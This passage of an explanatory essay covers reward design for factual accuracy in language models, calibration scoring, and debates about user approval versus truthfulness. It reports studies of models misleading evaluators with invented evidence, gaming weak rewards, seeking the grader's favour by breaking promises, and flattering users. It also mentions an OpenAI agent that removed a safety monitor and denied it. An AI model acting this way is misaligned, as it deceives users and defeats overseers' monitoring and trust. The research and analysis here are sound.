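They trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model, and the share of false claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6), so the model had mostly dropped falsehoods. Its score on a test of general helpfulness held steady, going from 54.7 to 53.9. Training with a reward based on the share of supported claims instead cut that score to 42.2. Training with a reward for overall quality, as judged by a language model, raised the share of false claims to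 65.4%. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, that judge raised the answer's score by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Answering "I don't know" also earns the point, because it contradicts nothing. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

A model could earn full reward by declining to answer every question. The penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages this, because under the exponential formula for training, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Suppose a model starts out answering a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. With an optimization strength β of 3, it answers correctly 70% of the time, wrongly 7% of the time and with "I don't know" 23% of the time.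 Correct answers are still three times as common as "I don't know". When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model did exploit the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular tests gave "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test it would score better on average than "I don't know".

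They propose negative marking with a stated confidence threshold, *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t* once the −*pt* on each side cancels. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

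With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 70% sure averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should say it doesn't know.

Leading models differ in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rest are questions it declines or answers only in part. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

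A model with high accuracy can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test in early November, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and guessed on more than two thirds of those it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, from about 59% right and 5% wrong. Subtracting one point per error corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2 for the same answers. Fable might well have declined more questions if it had known about the larger penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question.

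Another option is to have the model state its confidence and to score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that right-or-wrong rewards tend to make a model's confidence less reliable. They add a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model with an even chance of being right earns 0.25 on average if it says 50%, and only 0.09 if it says 90%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging negative marking over all possible thresholds.

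### When the judge is wrong

All these rewards depend on a person or program to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge rewards the answers it rates as correct, even when they are wrong, so training may also teach a model to be convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) was an early demonstration that training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it much more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program. With a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, approval of the story answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers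 that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The model had learned to defend its answers with selective or invented evidence.

For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. An automatic check set the reward according to whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the task, which is close to what the human evaluators checked. An automatic check that covers too little can be as easy to satisfy as a hurried person.

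In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this experiment shows. They found in the code that the reward model never saw the story, and that the model in training saw so little of it that more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and the newer model accounts for some of the difference, since it didn't show the original pattern even with the shortened stories. Still, a judge that can't see the evidence must rely mostly on how convincing an argument sounds, as must someone who rates an assistant's claims about an unfamiliar phone.

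A model can also learn to follow the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

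| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend's strength varied by test. These versions were unreleased, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used.

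The result matters for accuracy rewards because a model that aims to be truthful and one that aims to please the grader give identical answers as long as the grader is right. Their answers would differ on questions where the grader is mistaken, or where the model believes nobody is checking.

The evidence behind a verdict can be incomplete, too. Two of the researchers behind the reproduction checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The checker rejects a true claim if its search finds no support for it, so Amatya and colleagues think the precision figures are, if anything, too low. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about twenty points. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to leave out true but obscure facts. The all-or-nothing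 reward avoids this by penalizing only contradictions, but it lets through any invented claim that no page mentions. Both rewards will penalize new medical advice if the retrieved pages are out of date.

### What a check for truth leaves open

None of these checks can distinguish answer B, which explains why antibiotics won't help, from answer C, the passage on the structure of viruses, because both are entirely true.

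One remedy is to check for completeness as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines recall as the share of all correct and relevant facts that an answer includes. A checklist for the cold might include three facts: viruses cause colds, antibiotics don't act on viruses, and rest and fluids ease the symptoms. B covers all three and C perhaps one. But the paper bases its training reward on verified facts that the original model can already state, so the reward can't detect when an answer omits other facts.

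Many questions have no answer to check a reply against, such as whether to apologize to a friend or which of two cover letters is better. A checker can catch a false statement in the reply, but it can't determine whether the advice is good. Training on these questions needs another signal, and approval is the obvious candidate.

### Combining accuracy with approval

Suppose answer A is now a long reply with ten claims. Nine, about doses and side effects, are true, but the tenth, that the antibiotic will clear the cold, is false. B and C are entirely true. A reward model predicts how much this user will like each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares a weighted sum of accuracy (70%) and predicted approval (30%) with a threshold rule that rejects any answer containing a false claim and ranks the rest by predicted approval.

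| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Weighted sum | Threshold, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** | Rejected |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | **0.6** |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1 |

A scores higher on the weighted sum even though accuracy has more than twice the weight of approval, because enough approval can make up for a false claim. B wins only if accuracy has more than 75% of the weight. If A had 30 claims and only one was false, that threshold would be 90%, so no single weight is safe for every question.

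If the checker notices the false claim, the threshold rules out A however much the user likes it. Approval then ranks B above C, which accuracy couldn't do.

The difference also appears in training. Suppose the assistant starts by giving A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%, and β is 4. Training on the weighted sum raises A to 33%, while training with the threshold and a reward of −1 for rejected answers lowers A to below 0.1%. The smallest penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived would only have kept A at 30%.

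A threshold has to be strict to work. If it accepted answers with at least 90% of their claims true, answer A would pass and win on approval. But a strict threshold penalizes a slightly wrong date in a good answer as severely as dangerous advice, and when every answer fails, the model gets no signal about which was closest to passing. Artificial Analysis uses a compromise in a test of legal work, where a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, so someone has to decide which errors are material.

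Developers can also train a separate model for each quality. Meta did this in its hearts experiment but then combined the scores in a weighted sum, so the problem with such sums remained. The separate scores did at least show that helpfulness was falling.

FLAME, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, first classifies each request by whether it calls for facts. It then rewards precision in answers to factual requests, and instruction-following in answers to the rest. In the reproduction, biographies were even more accurate than the original paper had reported, but the claim that answers were no less helpful was not replicated. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model 38% of the time, compared with 51% in the original paper. The method also depends on classifying requests correctly. "Which antibiotic should I request?" can look like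 a request for practical help, and if the classifier labels it that way, answer A would not be checked for accuracy.

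## Should the user's choice or the truth have the last word?

A developer who rejects every answer containing a false claim has decided that no amount of user approval can make up for a falsehood. Some people would rather let users decide that. Others think an assistant should avoid falsehoods and also serve people's long-term interests or help them weigh the evidence themselves.

### Letting users decide

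OpenAI has often argued for leaving choices to users within firm safety limits. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, called the assistant a tool for empowering people and aimed to maximize users' autonomy wherever that was safe and feasible (OpenAI, 2025). It made as many rules as possible into weak defaults, which context alone can override, partly to avoid paternalism. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had defended an earlier version as a commitment to letting people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

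The main argument for giving the user's choice the last word is that people know things about their own lives that a developer doesn't, so what they choose is evidence of what is good for them. Developers also make mistakes, and one mistaken rule affects everyone who uses the assistant.

But a choice is good evidence of someone's interests only if they know what they are choosing between. The user with the cold wants relief and picks answer A, which names an antibiotic, because they believe the drug will help. Without that belief, but with the same aim, they would pick B, which explains that antibiotics won't help. A developer who treats the choice of A as evidence of the user's interests is mistaking a false belief about medicine for a preference.

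Correcting the error isn't really paternalistic either. Paternalism usually means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and a user who has read B can still ask the doctor for antibiotics. Some people would rather not know some things, such as their outlook with a serious illness, but an assistant can respect that by leaving the subject alone. Needless antibiotics also help resistant bacteria spread, which harms other people, so even someone who rejects all paternalism has a reason not to recommend them. The charge is stronger when a developer withholds information or tells people what to value.

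### A standard of truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made by a system that could feasibly have known better. A system that believed antibiotics cure colds could honestly recommend them, but it would fail this standard if the medical evidence was available to it. The standard is also easier to apply than a ban on lying, because evaluators don't have to establish what the system believed or intended.

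One argument for such a standard is that an assistant's agreement is weak evidence that users are right if they can get it just by wanting it. In the simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit*, training the assistant on users' satisfaction made its claims poor evidence of the truth. Even customers who heard the truth lost out, because they had no way to know it was true.

Someone has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Limiting the standard to claims on which the evidence is clear and having several independent evaluators would help. Leaving the matter to users doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the raters, the automatic checkers and the web pages they rely on already reflect views about what is true. Outsiders can at least contest an open standard.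 Still, a standard that a government enforces is much harder to escape than a company's private one, which users can avoid by leaving the company.

### Serving considered interests

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers optimize and test for users' long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training could continue for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where users can judge success immediately. The new mode would be for relationships, habits and hard decisions. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

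One example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user once that the other person is probably busy does no harm. Over several weeks, though, such replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and rating any single reply would not reveal this.

The researchers suggest three kinds of training signal, ordered here from the one that needs the fewest resources to the one that needs the most. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. For the second, a model could predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by how much people later regret them.

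Suppose such a model first predicts a 50% chance that the user will later say a conversation helped. The prediction falls to 40% when the assistant asks an awkward question, then rises to 70% as the user thinks it over. Weeks later, the user says the conversation helped (100%). If training rewards each change, the rewards are −0.1, +0.3 and +0.3, which add up to 0.5. The total always equals the final outcome minus the first prediction, whatever the predictions in between. Potential-based shaping, as this technique is called, spreads a late signal over earlier replies without changing which conversations get the most total reward. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, it doesn't help the developer decide which outcome to aim for.

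The researchers answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. The users who would benefit most from a coach may also be the least likely to choose one.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, contains draft instructions for an assistant that advises but doesn't decide. Under these instructions, the assistant should be more willing to disagree when more is at stake, state its disagreement directly, and then normally help with what the person has chosen. Forethought also tried four scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development because its safety team can't rule out that a new model is deceptive. The assistants mostly gave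 detailed strategic advice and rarely asked whether one person should be making the decision alone. The work took a couple of days and its conclusions are tentative, but it suggests that an assistant can fail someone even when it doesn't flatter them and gets its facts right.

The draft includes a test for when to challenge a user's framing of a question: "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" The user with the cold might not, because they would credit the antibiotic with their recovery. Anderson and colleagues partly address this problem by making truthfulness a separate training target, relying on something like the standard Evans and colleagues proposed.

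### Keeping the sources in view

Before ChatGPT existed, Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, criticized plans at Google to replace lists of results with conversational answers. They imagine someone who faces eviction and asks who can help. The matching pages come from government agencies, charities and predatory companies. A list shows this range, so the person learns what kinds of help exist. A composed answer might blend several pages and link to only one.

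In another example, someone in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without realizing that the number depends on their hospital or insurer. A list of results might alert them by showing the names of different organizations, but a single phone number wouldn't.

Shah and Bender also argue that a direct answer can endorse a false assumption in the question. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Google should have challenged the question, as an assistant should when a user asks "Which antibiotic should I request?"

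Their remedy is to tell people how widely experts support each view and what kind of source it comes from. Showing two sides of everything without this information would make a fringe claim look as respectable as a well-supported one.

People often judge sources badly. Pogacar and colleagues found that students made worse decisions with mostly wrong search results than with none, and voters in Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Sources help people who check them, including journalists and researchers who may then warn everyone else, but users who don't check still need the answer itself to be right.

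Some of the paper's technical claims are outdated. Shah and Bender wrote that no reasoning was involved when a language model got arithmetic right, and models now solve hard mathematical problems. Their main objection doesn't depend on whether models can reason, because even an accurate answer can hide the range of sources behind it.

### Three test cases

The four approaches differ most when the facts don't settle the question. The table applies a simple version of each to the cold, to the political question of whether the law should require companies to have more women on their boards, and to a game. In the game, a user writing a comic story asks the assistant to play a quack doctor who sells antibiotics for colds.

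| Approach | The cold | Women on boards | The quack doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users decide | Gives whichever answer the user prefers | Argues for the user's side | Plays the part |
| Truthfulness standard | Corrects the mistake | Corrects false facts but can't settle the question of values | Plays the part, but answers sincere questions truthfully |
| Considered interests | Corrects the mistake and suggests what might help | Helps the user examine their reasons | Plays the part, unless the game seems to be harming the user |
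| Sources in view | Corrects the mistake and shows the medical guidance | Sets out the main positions and who holds them | Adds little unless the user asks what is true |

For the cold, every approach except leaving the choice to users leads to B. The assistant can't avoid taking a view on the medicine, because naming an antibiotic implies that it might work.

The standard of truthfulness only partly settles how to answer the political question, since an answer can be one-sided without containing a false claim. Showing the range of positions works better, though someone has to decide which ones to include. An assistant that argued for each user's existing side might please everyone it talked to, but Anderson and colleagues worry that optimizing for individual satisfaction in this way would leave people with fewer of the shared facts they need to argue with each other.

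Considered interests are a poor guide in political disputes because people disagree about what they should want. Forethought recommends that assistants base disagreement on uncontroversial principles such as the common good, but people who accept that principle still disagree about what it requires.

In another of Forethought's scenarios, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritize, given what can pass and what voters in the state will like. In its ideal answer, the assistant recommends bills by those criteria, then separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither well but could matter enormously. This seems fair in one conversation, since the assistant is open about what it is doing. But if it gave every aide in Congress the same reminder, it could have more influence than most lobbyists, and whoever trained it would have chosen which cause it promoted.

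In the game, the user's wishes should count for much more. Both sides know the quack's claims are fiction, so they aren't false statements by the assistant, and a string of medical corrections would spoil the story. But if the user stops and asks, "Would that actually work on my cold?", the question is sincere, and the assistant should answer it truthfully even if the user would rather stay in the story. A single weight on accuracy can't teach the assistant to recognize when a user has stepped out of the game, so a developer has to train it to do so.

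### What developers say they want

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

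OpenAI's updated Model Spec tries to avoid both flattery and paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which optimizes for immediate approval fails people in the cases they didn't foresee, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made.

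Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective on contested questions. Otherwise, the model should approach these questions objectively, and it shouldn't assume that someone wants a one-sided answer based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. It seems reasonable to judge tone by users' approval and content by accuracy, but tone and content may be hard to separate in training. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer, the models made more factual errors.

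Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, and rules out even white lies. These rules cover sincere assertions, so playing the quack doctor would not count as lying. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is, and should encourage reliance on itself only where the person would endorse it on reflection. On contested political topics, it should by default offer balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it should not pretend that clear evidence is in doubt.

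OpenAI and Anthropic have quite similar aims in these cases but set them out differently. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't show what the model should do when the values conflict.

Models' behavior falls short of both documents. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The week before, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores average over many kinds of rules, so a model could score well and still flatter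 people. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, cites the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between rules and behavior.

The evidence on Claude is mixed. Under its constitution, Claude should be well calibrated, meaning its confidence should match its chance of being right. But on the factual test from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 often guessed when it didn't know the answer. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, though, giving Claude 4.6 Opus a profile of the user barely increased its inappropriate agreement.

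Who decides is also unsettled. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for AI that many people can understand and help shape, over AI that a few control. OpenAI invites the public to object to the Spec, but it writes the text, sets the boundaries and trains the models itself. Because the Spec describes how a model should behave, OpenAI could formally comply with it while still training on users' thumbs-up ratings or choosing between versions by how often users return.

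### What the business rewards

Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and user-retention targets reward continued interaction, even when people would be better off with less of it. They infer this from how these businesses work and don't measure the effect.

A company's incentive to prolong conversations depends on who pays for them. Suppose each message costs the company 2 cents to answer. If users pay $20 a month, the company has $14 left after those costs from a user who sends 300 messages, and only $8 from one who sends 600. If it instead earns 3 cents per message from advertising, it has $3 and $6 left. A flat subscription therefore gives the company a reason to keep conversations short, as long as the user renews, while advertising gives it a reason to prolong them.

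In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay ad-free because advertisements would create an incentive to optimize for engagement. Each company had a commercial interest in presenting its choice as good for users. A promise about advertisers' influence also doesn't prevent a company from training its assistant to keep people coming back.

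Subscriptions don't necessarily reward accuracy, either. The user with the cold will be at least as willing to renew after A as after B. But a hospital that audits an assistant's medical advice would presumably refuse to pay for A, so a developer has a better reason to care about accuracy when its customers can check the answers.

Competition makes this harder. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI let businesses that build on its models restrict what users can do, and trusted that those who went too far would lose customers. That may work for restrictions, because users notice them, but it offers little protection against pleasing falsehoods that users often miss. A company that made its assistant more willing to correct people could lose some users to a rival whose assistant agreed with them.

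Users don't always reward flattery, though. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. If El and Zou's sales experiment is a guide, a company that gave up pleasing falsehoods might lose less business than it fears.

Competition for daily use can lead companies to optimize for engagement. Meta, for example, tuned its AI characters for engagement and did not list accuracy among its most important measures. That choice is easier to defend for characters in a game than for an assistant that people ask about their health, but many people use the same product for both.
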